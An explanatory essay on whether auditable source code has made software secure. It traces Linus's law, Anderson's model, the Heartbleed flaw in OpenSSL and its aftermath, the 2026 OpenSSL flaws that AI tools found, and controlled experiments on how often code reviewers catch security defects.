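# Has auditable source code made software secure? The record, and the comparison with neural networks

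## What readable code was expected to do for security

Source code is the text of a computer program as programmers write and read it. Before a machine can run it, another program, called a compiler, translates it into machine instructions. The compiled program is a long series of numbers that few people can follow. Computer security specialists have argued since at least the 1970s about how much being able to read the source code helps security.

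An old argument holds that people can secure programs because they can read them. It is now commonly extended to conclude that people cannot secure neural networks, which they cannot read. Nobody writes down the rules that a network follows. Training sets its weights, the many numbers that determine what it does. Several decades of records bear on the claim about programs.

### The terms, on one small example

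Here is a piece of a program, in the language C, that stores a name someone has typed.

```
int store_name(char *slot, const char *name, size_t length) {
    if (length > 64) return ERROR;
    memcpy(slot, name, length);
    return OK;
}
```

The slot has room for 64 characters. The second line rejects longer names, and the third copies the name into the slot. If the programmer forgets the second line, a 200-character name runs past the end of the slot and overwrites whatever the program keeps next to it. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully can sometimes take over the program. The missing line is therefore a flaw, or vulnerability, which is a mistake that an attacker can use. An ordinary bug has no known use to an attacker, as in Needham's example, in *Security and open source*, of a library that gets the square root of 2 wrong and everything else right. A patch is a change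 that repairs a program, in this case by adding the missing line.

Published flaws usually receive an entry in a public list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Heartbleed, which went unnoticed for two years in the public code of the encryption library OpenSSL, is CVE-2014-0160. The list includes only flaws that someone has found and published, so it can't show how many remain undiscovered. The lifetime of a flaw runs from the change that introduced it to its discovery or its repair, depending on the study. If the length check was removed in March 2015, a colleague noticed in March 2018 and the patch came out that May, the lifetime is 36 or 38 months. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not know about, or that attackers exploited before the makers knew. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone adds on purpose and can trigger with a chosen input. For example,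 an extra line of code could skip the length check for any name beginning with a secret word.

People look for flaws in several ways. In code review, people or tools read a change, usually before the project accepts it. A colleague might notice that the new version of `store_name` is missing a line and ask why. An audit is a deliberate search of existing code, as when a specialist checks every copying instruction in a ten-year-old program. Static analysis uses a tool to examine code without running it, and might flag each `memcpy` call with an unchecked length. Fuzzing, a cruder method, automatically runs the program on millions of generated names, some extremely long, and checks for crashes.

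Code is auditable if someone who can understand what the program does is able to inspect it, whether or not anyone has. Software is open source if anyone may read its source code, and closed source if only the owner and people the owner allows can read it. Closed source code is therefore also auditable, but by fewer people. Outsiders can also reverse-engineer the compiled program, though that takes much longer than reading the source.

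### The same rule in a network

A neural network can apply the rule on the second line of `store_name`. This one is a toy with hand-picked numbers:

```
 1.31   -0.42    1.12
-0.87    0.95   -0.74
 0.58    0.16    0.49
```

The grid's input is the length of the name divided by 100. Each row multiplies that input by its first number, adds its second, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and multiplies by its third. The name is refused if the sum of the three rows' results, minus 0.45, is above zero. That total is about −0.012 for a name of 64 characters and about +0.012 for a name of 65, so the grid and the line of C give the same answer for every length.

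The number 64 is not in the grid, and no single row is the length check. The limit comes from all ten numbers together (the nine in the grid and the 0.45). A patient reader can still recover it from ten numbers by algebra, but large networks have billions of weights, and nobody chose any of them. Training adjusted each one repeatedly until the outputs improved, and the same weight may contribute to many behaviours. But a programmer wrote `length > 64` for a purpose, so a reviewer can ask what the purpose was, whether 64 is the right figure, and whether the program's other copying instructions have their own checks.

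Someone with white-box access to a neural network can still inspect and change its weights and internal activity, while other users can only give it inputs and read its outputs. But the inspector has no text that states the rule the network follows. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for security.

### Three claims that often travel as one

The oldest claim is that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) listed this principle, called open design, among eight for the parts of a system that guard information. Under it, protection should rest on keys and passwords, which people can guard more easily, and never on the attacker's ignorance of how the mechanism works. *CSE 127* (Levchenko, 2017), a university course on computer security, showed students the original page 42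 years later. Cryptographers adopted the idea well before 1975. According to *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* (Anderson), they have assumed since the nineteenth century that the opponent knows everything about a system except the key.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recorded a dissent, which they associated with people used to military security. The dissenters accepted that a mechanism must hold even against someone who knows how it works. They would still have kept the design secret, because secrecy makes an attack harder and, in particular, raises the attacker's risk of detection. The dissent is reasonable and compatible with the principle. But the principle does not require anyone to read the design, because a mechanism that stays secure after its design is published would be just as secure if nobody read what was published.

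A second claim is that anyone can check the code. Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that when the keys are kept separate, many reviewers can examine a mechanism without endangering it, and sceptical users can satisfy themselves that the system is adequate. Ford, in *Open vs. Closed*, gives voting software as the strongest example, because the alternative is to trust a single vendor with an election. For open source, it is true almost by definition that anyone is permitted to check. But a sceptical user also needs the skill to spot a problem and some assurance that the compiled program on the machine came from the published source.

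Another claim, that many people do check the code, is a prediction about behaviour. Its best-known form comes from *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (Raymond, 1997), a talk that became a book in 1999. It tried to explain why Linux, an operating system built by scattered volunteers, worked so well. Raymond wrote "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and named this Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. In a longer, more careful version, he wrote that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly characterise almost every problem and the fix will be obvious to someone. Raymond also printed a correction from Torvalds, who said that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is the harder part.

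Raymond later explained how access to source code would help people trace bugs. Users who cannot see the source report symptoms, leave out the background and seldom say how to reproduce the fault, whereas users who can see it may point to the line. A complex bug can have many routes from symptom back to cause, and each person tracing it in effect tries a different one. Many people working at once will then find the cause sooner than a few more skilled people working in sequence, because somebody is likely to find the easy route early.

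All of this starts from a symptom, so the law fits security badly. Saltzer and Schroeder had noted that mistakes which open a forbidden way in do not show up in normal use, because normal users never try it. Without its length check, for example, `store_name` works perfectly for everyone with an ordinary name. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that protection mechanisms need line-by-line inspection and should be small enough to make it feasible. Raymond's main evidence was that Linux ran for months or years without stopping, when a system so complex, with so many contributors, ought to have collapsed if the law were false. That is decent evidence about bugs people run into during normal use, but weak evidence about bugs only an attacker would look for.

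The security specialist Bruce Schneier (1999) argued in *Crypto-Gram* that no amount of testing by ordinary users will uncover a security flaw, so experts have to evaluate the code several times, from different angles, over years. A company can hire such experts, but publishing the source is a cheaper way to get them. Schneier therefore predicted that after two years in public, open code should contain many fewer flaws than closed code, because outside readers will have found flaws and programmers will have fixed them. This would happen only if people examined the code and the flaws were fixed promptly. Schneier warned that "simply publishing the code does not automatically mean that people will examine it", and could name a dozen open source security libraries that nobody had ever evaluated.

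Later critics mostly expanded on that second condition. *Review by many eyes does not always prevent buggy code* (opensource.com, 2017) calls the belief in many eyes a dangerous myth, because there are now far too many projects for each to attract readers and few people are qualified to judge subjects such as encryption. The article still prefers open code, because even fewer people review closed code. In *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*, on the blog Coding Horror, Jeff Atwood distinguishes people who use a program from people who read its code. He adds that writing new code is easier than understanding someone else's, so code is written faster than it is reviewed.

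So a person can be certain of the first claim and accept the second without knowing whether anyone has read a particular program. Only the third claim gives a reason to expect that program to have fewer flaws.

### What "secure" might mean

If people do read the code, one expected benefit is that few flaws remain, but nobody can observe how many remain. Ford objects that counts of flaws cover only those that somebody has disclosed, and the number disclosed depends on how many people were looking and how hard.

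Another answer is that flaws are short-lived. This fits Schneier's argument best, since he saw no reason to think open code is better when it is first written. A flaw's lifetime can be measured once the flaw is found. Ford discusses a related measure, "days of risk", which counts the days between a flaw's publication and its repair. People disagree about whether switching off the affected service counts as a repair or only an official patch does. And because the count starts at publication, a program can score well even if it had contained the flaw for ten years.

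Security can also mean that attacks take more effort. By this measure, readable code may well do harm, at least for a while. Attackers can read how the program works, which they would have to reconstruct if the source were closed. When a patch appears, they can also see exactly what it repaired and build an attack on every machine that hasn't installed it.

Users ultimately care about suffering less harm. This is the hardest benefit to credit to the code, because harm depends on who is attacking and on how people set up and run their machines. Ford gives the example of an internet-connected computer running MS-DOS, a Microsoft system already obsolete at the time. Measured by the chance of a break-in, it might count as more secure than a fully patched Windows XP machine, simply because hardly anyone was still looking for MS-DOS machines to attack.

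The four measures can move in opposite directions. A company that publishes the source code of an old program immediately makes the program easier to attack. If capable people then read the code and users install the resulting patches, the number of remaining flaws falls over the following years. Whether the program has become more secure therefore depends on which measure is used and when.

Anderson worked out when these effects should cancel. In the model, a program has many bugs, and the chance that bug *i* survives *t* tests is e^(−*Eᵢt*), where *Eᵢ* is larger for bugs that are easier to hit. Testing removes the obvious bugs first, so after long testing the chance of failure falls only slowly, roughly as *K*/*t*, where *K* reflects the initial quality of the code. Suppose hiding the source makes every bug λ times harder to find. (Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature systems.)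 If only the attackers lose the source, their chance of finding a bug drops to *K*/(λ*t*). If the testers lose it too, their *t* tests remove only as many bugs as *t*/λ tests would have with the source. The two factors of λ then cancel, and the attackers' chance is *K*/*t*, the same as if everyone could read the source.

The proof assumes that bugs are numerous and independent, that people find them at random, and that somebody fixes them at once. Anderson did not believe these conditions hold in practice, but the result is useful because it shows where to look for an advantage. Vendors, for example, delay fixes. According to a study Anderson cites, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Evaluators paid by the vendor often find fewer bugs than hostile outsiders do. After someone publishes a new kind of attack, both attackers and defenders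 can read the Linux source to see whether it applies, which takes far less work than trying the attack on Windows.

### No unreadable twin

The best test of whether publishing source code makes software more secure would be to publish the source of one copy of a program, keep the source of another copy secret, give both the same programmers, users and attackers, and compare them after ten years. No such pair exists, so every real comparison is between different programs, which differ in age, size, popularity and authors as well as in who may read the source.

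Anderson's comparison of Windows and Linux leaves the effect of readable code uncertain. Each system then had about fifty reported flaws a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. More users means more testing, so by the model Windows should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable, but it was not. Anderson surmised that Linux had made up the gap through better initial code and more effective testing. Readability could account for either advantage, but so could other factors. Anderson also mentions that skilled graduate students donate labour to open projects and that commercial deadlines make good programmers careless, and the figures do not rule out these explanations.

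Following a single program over time does not solve the problem. Raymond ran the mail program fetchmail as a deliberate test of the Linux method and was delighted with the bug reports, but he had no privately developed version to compare it with. When a company opens the source code of an old program and the number of reported flaws jumps, the increase may be due to bad code or good readers, and the number of reports is not enough to tell which. Ford gave up on measurement for the time being and weighed the arguments instead.

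That is probably too pessimistic, since a record with no control group can still refute a strong claim. One serious flaw that remained for years in well-known public code is enough to refute the idea that publication by itself brings competent readers. But it doesn't show how the same program would have fared if its source had been kept secret.

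## Heartbleed: two years unnoticed in public code

Heartbleed was a flaw of that kind. It was in OpenSSL, which web servers, mail servers and even printers use to encrypt their connections, from the end of 2011 until April 2014. Anyone could have read the faulty lines during that time. The mistake was small, and a reader who understood `store_name` can understand it.

### One missing check

When a browser opens a secure web page, the browser and the server use a protocol called TLS to encrypt what they send each other. An optional TLS extension called heartbeat lets either machine check that the other is still there by sending a short message, whose contents the other sends back. According to *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014), a request has one byte for its type, two bytes for the length of the contents, then the contents, then at least 16 bytes of random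 padding.

Suppose the contents are the word `cat`. A correct request gives the length as 3 and takes up 1 + 2 + 3 + 16 = 22 bytes. The server copies 3 bytes from its memory, starting where `cat` begins, and sends them back.

An attacker could send the same 22-byte message, but with 64,000 in the length field. OpenSSL did not compare that number with the size of the message it had received. It copied 64,000 bytes, starting at the `c`: the three letters, the attacker's 16 bytes of padding, and 63,981 bytes of whatever the program had stored after them in memory. It sent all of this back to the attacker, who could then repeat the request.

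The repair adds the comparison. In simplified form:

```
if (1 + 2 + claimed_length + 16 > message_length) return 0;
memcpy(reply, contents, claimed_length);
```

For the honest request, the sum on the first line is 22, which is no more than the 22 bytes received, so the server replies. For the attacker's request, the sum is 64,019, so the server drops the request.

The leaked memory could hold passwords, other users' messages or the server's private key, the secret number a site uses to prove its identity. Heartbleed only read memory, whereas `store_name` without its check overwrites it. Reading memory doesn't damage it, so the server kept running normally and its owner had no symptom to report.

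### Two discoveries in twelve days

Robin Seggelmann wrote the heartbeat code. He and a reviewer both failed to notice the missing check, according to Datamation's *Does Heartbleed Disprove ‘Open Source is Safer’?*. The project added the code on 31 December 2011 and released it in version 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012. Seggelmann concluded that OpenSSL needed more reviewers. Datamation reasonably objected that this is circular, because if every surviving flaw proves that too few people looked, no flaw could ever count against the many-eyes argument.

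OpenSSL had few people working on it, only one of them full-time, as Wheeler noted in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (2014). Its money came mainly from contracts for specific work. The project had also turned some money away, so lack of funds was only part of the problem.

The flaw had gone unreported for almost 27 months when Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found it on 21 March 2014 while reviewing the source code. Twelve days later, on 2 April, the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it independently with a new extension to its fuzzing tool. Only Mehta's method depended on the source code, since a fuzzer that sends malformed messages to a running server can work just as well on a closed program.

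Google patched its own servers on the day of the discovery and told OpenSSL on 1 April. The network companies CloudFlare and Akamai also learned of the flaw early. OpenSSL published a fix on 7 April, after learning that a second group had found the flaw. Some makers of Linux systems had less than a day's warning, while Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper found out at the same time as everyone else, including attackers.

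### How far the repair reached

Nobody had kept track of which servers used heartbeats, so Durumeric and colleagues had to estimate the exposure afterwards. They concluded that roughly 24% to 55% of the secure sites among the million most popular websites had initially been vulnerable. The upper figure comes from their first scan, within 48 hours of the announcement. It found that 60% of secure sites supported heartbeats and that 91% of those ran server software known to be vulnerable. The figure assumes that all of these sites started out with the flaw. The lower figure is based on support for two newer versions of TLS, which OpenSSL had introduced in the same release as heartbeats. An earlier survey had found them on 32.6% of secure sites, and 72.7% of those ran vulnerable software.

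The researchers' scanner had a bug that recorded a site as safe whenever the test timed out, so it missed between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable machines. They noticed the bug and corrected for it where they could.

At least 44 of the top 100 sites had been vulnerable, but all 100 had installed the repair within 48 hours. Across the top million, about 11% of secure sites were still vulnerable at that point, and 3% were almost two months later. A vulnerable site also needed a new private key and a new certificate, the document that ties the key to the site's name, because an attacker might already have copied the old key. Among sites still vulnerable on 9 April, 73% installed the repair within the month, but only 10% replaced their certificates. Of the sites that replaced them, 14% kept the old key, which made the replacement useless.

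Durumeric and colleagues also searched recorded network traffic from four locations, covering parts of the two years before the announcement, and found no attempt to use the flaw. That makes widespread early attacks unlikely, though it can't exclude a few careful ones. They recorded the first attempt 21 and a half hours after the announcement and eventually counted 5,948, two thirds of them from a public service that let people test websites for the flaw. Wheeler cites a successful attack elsewhere, a breach at the American hospital company Community Health Systems that began with Heartbleed and exposed the records of an estimated 4.5 million patients.

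Three weeks after the announcement, the researchers randomly split the contacts for the remaining vulnerable machines into two groups and wrote to one group first. After eight days, 39.5% of the notified contacts had begun repairs, compared with 26.8% of the others. All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey already knew about Heartbleed, but several had missed some machines or did not control them.

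### Why the tools missed it

Programmers had been running automated tools on OpenSSL for years, and many of those tools look for reads and writes past the end of a block of memory. Wheeler checked the main commercial static analysers and found that none, in its normal configuration, would have caught Heartbleed. A class taught by the computer scientist John Regehr examined some of the 151 defects that one of these analysers, Coverity, reported in OpenSSL. Regehr was puzzled that Heartbleed was not among the 151.

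To catch Heartbleed, an analyser has to follow the claimed length from the network, where an attacker controls it, to the copying instruction. In OpenSSL that path ran through several layers of indirect calls. GrammaTech's tool could trace such paths, but its makers had left the feature off because it was too slow. When they turned it on for the right part of the code, it found the flaw, but Wheeler reasonably doesn't count this because they already knew where to look. Synopsys' *Detecting Heartbleed with static analysis* describes a new rule that Coverity's makers added, which catches the flaw. According to an unnamed user at a government laboratory, the free tool CQual++ could apparently have found Heartbleed in advance, but is hard to run and interpret.

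Ordinary tests missed Heartbleed for a simpler reason. Most check that correct input gives correct output, and a properly working machine states the length of its heartbeat message correctly. Programmers sometimes measure how much of a program their tests exercise, but this can reveal only existing lines that the tests skipped, not the missing length check that caused Heartbleed.

Fuzzers send malformed input, but they usually watch for crashes, and reading past the end of a block of memory seldom causes one. AddressSanitizer, a tool available from 2012, makes the program stop as soon as it reads memory it shouldn't. In 2015 Hanno Böck, who led a project to fuzz free software, combined it with the fuzzer american fuzzy lop and rediscovered Heartbleed in six hours on modest hardware.

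Böck's trial shows that an automatic search can find this kind of mistake with few resources once somebody sets it up properly. But Böck acknowledged that the fuzzer had improved a good deal since Heartbleed's discovery and probably could not have found the flaw easily at the time. In a message that Wheeler (2015) quotes, Michal Zalewski, who wrote the fuzzer, recalled being sceptical when other projects made such claims and thought it only fair to treat this one the same way.

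OpenSSL managed some of its own memory instead of leaving the job to the operating system. Theo de Raadt, founder of the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, complained that this bypassed protections that might have blocked the leak. Two researchers, Kupsch and Miller, first reported that it would also have kept tools like AddressSanitizer from detecting the bug. Wheeler and another specialist, Chris Rohlf, then read the code separately and concluded that it would not, and Kupsch and Miller corrected their paper. Experts with access to all the source code had disagreed about what it did, even while many people were examining OpenSSL.

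### Unread, or repaired in days

Two days after the announcement, Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, rejected the idea that open source is inherently more secure. "What matters is that people really look", he wrote in *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* (2014), and they need to look with automated tools as well as their eyes. He added that looking is not enough without careful design by people trained in security, and that most programmers lack that training. Greg DeKoenigsberg, a software executive quoted in Datamation, blamed a belief in "open source pixie dust".

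Others thought the system had worked. On the blog mathbabe, *Does OpenSSL bug prove that open source code doesn’t work?* (2014) argued that open source had done what it should, but had taken two years instead of two days. It added that paid programmers are also quicker to fix bugs that stop a program than bugs that silently leak data. A commenter replied that saying open source had worked was like saying the Titanic's lifeboats had worked. Datamation conceded that Heartbleed had damaged the many-eyes argument, but thought the quick, public response made up for it and doubted that a closed-source vendor would have been as open.

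Raymond, who had coined the many-eyes law, defended large automated test suites in remarks that Wheeler quotes. He held that conventional methods, applied rigorously enough, come close to producing software that never breaks. Wheeler agreed about ordinary bugs but pointed out that security tests must include input that the program ought to reject. On this point, Raymond's defence depends on someone doing the dull work of writing those tests rather than on the number of readers.

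The two sides are mostly discussing different stages, and the critics have the better case on finding flaws. "Unread" is slightly too strong, since at least one reviewer had read the change, but the code was public in a famous library for over two years before a reader noticed the missing line. Durumeric and colleagues thought a code review would probably have uncovered the flaw. One review had missed it and another, at Google, found it, so much depends on who is reading and what they are looking for.

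Defenders of open source are right that access to the code helps with repair. Google could fix its own copy 17 days before the official repair because it had the source, while a customer of a closed library would normally have had to wait for the vendor. But until the official repair on 7 April, this access helped hardly anyone except companies that employed capable engineers or had contacts at companies that did.

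There is no closed-source version of OpenSSL to compare it with. Microsoft's web server was unaffected by Heartbleed, but so were servers using GnuTLS and other open-source libraries, which either included the check that OpenSSL lacked or did not implement heartbeats.

### What money and forks changed

After Heartbleed, an industry programme called the Core Infrastructure Initiative put money into OpenSSL. The OpenBSD project also made LibreSSL, and Google made BoringSSL for its own use. Both are forks, separate versions that started from a copy of OpenSSL's code.

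*You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) used the forks as a rough experiment to study how flaws relate to the amount of code. OpenSSL had 269,179 lines of C and C++ on the day of the announcement. Within about three months, LibreSSL's programmers had deleted some 60,000 lines and BoringSSL's some 180,000. The researchers looked at 59 flaws that were in OpenSSL in April 2014 but came to light only after both forks had appeared. In July 2014, 44 of these were still in LibreSSL and 35 were still in BoringSSL.

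Deleting code therefore removed flaws, though BoringSSL lost about 70% of its code and only 41% of its flaws. The figure of 44 is better evidence of how much reading code can miss. Security-minded programmers had spent three months going through this notorious code, and that many flaws were still there for others to find. The count slightly understates what the programmers achieved, because it leaves out any flaws found and repaired during those months. It is also far higher than the official record. From 2010 to 2020 the public CVE list had 153 entries for OpenSSL, six for LibreSSL and one for BoringSSL.

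Heartbleed was shorter-lived than the typical OpenSSL flaw. Blessing and colleagues measured lifetimes from the release of the first affected version to the release of the repair. The median for 143 OpenSSL flaws was 4.14 years, twice Heartbleed's lifetime by the same measure. Across four major versions, they found roughly one flaw per thousand lines added, a minimum because it counts only published flaws. The rate was highest, at 1.76 per thousand, in the version that introduced Heartbleed, perhaps because so many people searched that version afterwards.

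In the eight libraries the researchers studied, only 27% of the flaws concerned cryptography, while 37% were errors in handling memory, like the one in `store_name`. So a shortage of people who understand encryption can't be the main reason that readers missed these flaws.

### Twelve more flaws in January 2026

On 27 January 2026 OpenSSL announced repairs for 12 flaws. AISLE, a security company, had found all of them with an AI system that searches code, although OpenSSL's own list, *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, also credits an outside researcher for one. AISLE had begun running the system on OpenSSL only in August 2025, and it found its first three flaws that month. Those three had gone undetected for between about one year and more than 15 years, according to AISLE.

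OpenSSL's list gives the versions that each of the 12 affects, and the release dates of those versions set a minimum age:

| Oldest version listed | Released | Flaws | Minimum age in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0.2 | January 2015 | 3 | 11 years |
| 1.1.1 | September 2018 | 4 | 7 years |
| 3.0 | September 2021 | 1 | 4 years |
| 3.3 | April 2024 | 2 | 21 months |
| 3.4 | October 2024 | 1 | 15 months |
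| 3.5 | April 2025 | 1 | 9 months |

The flaws can be older than the list indicates. One entry gives 3.3 as the oldest affected version, but according to its description, the faulty code arrived in 3.2. AISLE dates some of the flaws to 1998, the year the OpenSSL project began, but that is the company's own figure and the list gives no such dates. At least seven of the 12 had been in released code for seven years or more. The flaws had gone unnoticed despite funding, forks and a decade of attention.

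All seven of those older flaws have OpenSSL's lowest severity rating, and several are in functions that few programs call, which helps explain how they lasted. The two most serious flaws were newer and of a very familiar kind. In one, OpenSSL copied a value from a message into a fixed-size slot without checking that it fitted, which might have let an attacker take over the program. In the other, the program copied data into a 64-byte slot using a length taken from an untrusted file, the same mistake as `store_name` without its second line.

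AISLE sells this kind of search and did not say in its announcement how many false alarms there were. But OpenSSL's maintainers confirmed the flaws, praised the reports, and adopted AISLE's proposed repairs for five of the 12. AISLE also reported six problems that the maintainers fixed before the code reached any release. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, agreed with the company that this is what successful AI security research looks like. It is close to the repeated expert examination of public code that Schneier had asked for in 1999, except that software now does much of the examining.

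Researchers are still finding flaws in OpenSSL. An April release fixed seven, five of them found by AISLE. A June release fixed 18, including a serious one that a researcher found with Anthropic's Claude, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenSSL Patches High-Severity Vulnerability Found With AI*. A release on 1 December fixed 16 more, 13 of them of low severity, according to Linuxiac's *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). Together with January's release, that makes 53 flaws in a year, compared with an average of 14 a year from 2010 to 2020. Better searching probably accounts for much of the rise, but programmers also keep adding code. Five of December's flaws were in OpenSSL's support for QUIC, a newer way of carrying web traffic.

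One flaw that OpenSSL repaired in September resembled Heartbleed. When a connection stalled at the wrong moment, OpenSSL could resend a message from the wrong place in memory and leak what was there, unencrypted, to the other side. The Hacker News' *OpenSSL Fixes High-Severity DTLS Flaw That Can Leak Heap Memory Unencrypted* (2026) lists affected versions back to 1.0.2. The flaw was in DTLS, the variant of TLS for which engineers had originally wanted heartbeats, and it exposes far fewer programs than Heartbleed did. OpenSSL has reported no attacks and has not said whether an attacker could cause the stall.

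## Experiments on what code reviewers find

The Heartbleed episode can't show how likely an ordinary reader is to notice such a mistake, since one reviewer missed it before its release and another found it two years later. Researchers can measure this in experiments by asking programmers to review code with known flaws and counting how many notice them. Unlike anyone working from the public list of flaws, these researchers know at least some of the flaws there were to find.

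### Thirty hired reviewers

In 2013 Edmundson and colleagues published an experiment in which they hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application by hand. The application had seven known flaws of three common kinds. One kind was SQL injection, in which a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command, so a visitor can change the command by typing the right text.

None of the 30 reviewers found all seven flaws, but fairly good reviewers could easily have produced this result. If each reviewer had a 60% chance of finding each flaw, the chance of any one reviewer finding all seven would be 0.6⁷, or about 3%, and there would be a 43% chance that none of the 30 did. But if the chance of finding each flaw were 80%, at least one of the 30 would almost certainly have found them all. A single very obscure flaw would also have been enough to prevent a perfect score.

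More experienced developers did not do reliably better. *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security* (Thompson, 2017) notes that the effect of experience was not statistically significant. However, 30 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. *A Survey on Developer-Centred Security* (Tahaei and Vaniea, 2019) cites one study in which developers with more years of experience wrote more secure code and another in which experience made no difference.

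Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, with a correlation of 0.39. Some of their apparent skill may therefore have been a greater willingness to report possible flaws. Someone also has to sort through the extra reports.

### The same mistake in two forms

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 participants, most of them working programmers, about 140 lines of Java from a system for managing employees' holidays. They did not mention security. Each participant received one of two versions at random, both of which lacked a check on input, like `store_name` without its second line. One version contained an SQL injection, and the other accepted a whole number without checking its range, so a user could gain something by entering a negative number.

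Of the 80 people who reviewed the SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it. Of the 66 who reviewed the unchecked number, 14 (21%) did. The share who found the injection was about three times as high. The paper describes the injection as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure is a ratio of odds. SQL injection is in textbooks and is recognisable, whereas readers have to work out for themselves what harm a negative number could do.

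The researchers had also put an ordinary bug into both versions, to check that people were taking the task seriously. Of the 66 people whose version had the unchecked number, 37 found the ordinary bug, more than twice as many as found the flaw. This supports the objection that Linus's law applies better to bugs than to flaws. But in the other version more people found the flaw than the bug, so flaws are not always harder to see, though unfamiliar ones seem to be.

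The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a flaw, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 people found the injection and seven found the unchecked number. Even so, 45 of the 66 never found the unchecked number, although they knew that the roughly 140 lines contained a flaw. Some had mistaken the ordinary bug for the flaw and stopped looking.

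### Asking for security

A follow-up experiment tested how much the request itself matters. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) gave 150 people 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two flaws. It wrote the user's password, unencrypted, to a log file when a database error occurred, and it scrambled stored passwords with MD5, a method attackers have long been able to break.

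Of 33 people who received no special instructions, one found the password in the log and seven noticed MD5. The one who found the password worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake. Of 41 people asked to look for security problems, 19 found the password and 25 noticed MD5.

Two further groups received a checklist along with the same request, but the checklist made no significant difference, even when it consisted of seven questions the researchers had written for this code with both flaws in mind. Most of the benefit came from changing what people were looking for. Knowledge also mattered, since several people who missed the MD5 flaw despite the request said they lacked the knowledge or experience to spot it. Two professional security engineers who tried the exercise beforehand found both flaws before reading the checklist.

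In ordinary work, reviewers are seldom asked to look for security flaws. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) reports a survey in which only nine developers named security when asked an open question about what they look for in a review. When the question mentioned security, 111 said they always consider it. The paper on the 2021 experiment cites a study of Chromium, the open source project behind Google's Chrome browser, in which about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws.

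Real reviewers may find more than the participants in these experiments did, because they know their own project and will have to deal with its mistakes. The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code in return for a five-dollar donation to charity. On the other hand, 357 of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment left before finishing, and those who stayed were probably more patient than most.

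### How many readers would be enough

If each reviewer has a probability *p* of noticing a flaw, and they work independently, the chance that all *n* reviewers miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one notices is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Edmundson's result is easily compatible with a *p* of 60%, and at that rate three reviewers have a 94% chance of catching a flaw and four have a 97% chance. The two later experiments give a separate *p* for each flaw:

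| Flaw | Instructions | Found by | Reviewers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | none | 52 of 80 | 3 |
| Unchecked number | none | 14 of 66 | 13 |
| MD5 | none | 7 of 33 | 13 |
| MD5 | look for security problems | 25 of 41 | 4 |
| Password in log | none | 1 of 33 | 98 |
| Password in log | look for security problems | 19 of 41 | 5 |

The figure of 98 is very uncertain because it depends on a single person. The true number could be below 20 or in the thousands. Still, a sentence of instruction appears to help more than several extra readers, and it takes much less effort. Few changes get close to 13 reviewers, and the change that introduced Heartbleed had one.

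The formula also overstates the chance that real projects will catch a flaw, because their reviewers are not independent. The unchecked number was found by 21% of reviewers, so ten reviewers picked at random would have about a 91% chance of catching it. But if teammates all had the same habits, so that in 21% of teams everyone checked for negative numbers and in the rest nobody did, ten reviewers from one team would have a 21% chance, the same as one reviewer. Real teams fall between these extremes, but colleagues share training, coding guidelines and assumptions about who is responsible for security. One participant who missed MD5 had assumed that there would be a separate security assessment. If everyone on a team assumes this, adding another member to the review won't help much.

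*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that let one through. The kinds of defect that reviewers caught differed from the kinds they missed. A second reviewer from the same project is therefore likely to be weakest on the same kinds as the first. Someone who wanted to slip a flaw past reviewers could choose one of the kinds they tend to miss.

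### More developers, more flaws

Linus's law seems to predict that code many people work on will have fewer flaws. Fred Brooks predicted the opposite in *The Mythical Man-Month*, arguing that each extra programmer adds to the work of communicating. Meneely and Williams (2009) tested both predictions on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in the version Red Hat sold as Enterprise Linux 4. They compared the known flaws in each file with the record of who had changed it.

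Files that many developers had changed were more likely to contain a known flaw. Meneely and Williams (2010) repeated the analysis with 18 more months of Linux flaws and two more open source projects, the programming language PHP and the network analyser Wireshark. *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, Meneely's doctoral dissertation on the same three projects, reports that files changed by six or more developers were more likely to have at least one flaw discovered after release than files changed by fewer. Only 3% to 6% of files had such a flaw.

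This is a correlation, and crowding may not be the cause. A large, complicated file at the centre of a program needs changes from many people, and it would probably have more flaws whoever wrote it. Researchers and attackers may also search important files harder, so more of the flaws in those files become known. The study also counted people who changed a file, which they can do without reading all of it, whereas Linus's law is about people who read or test the code.

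Counting reviewers avoids only the last of these problems. Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014) counted them for Chromium in *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*, and again found that files with more reviewers were more likely to have flaws. But a sensible project sends its riskiest changes to more reviewers, so this correlation doesn't show that adding reviewers causes flaws.

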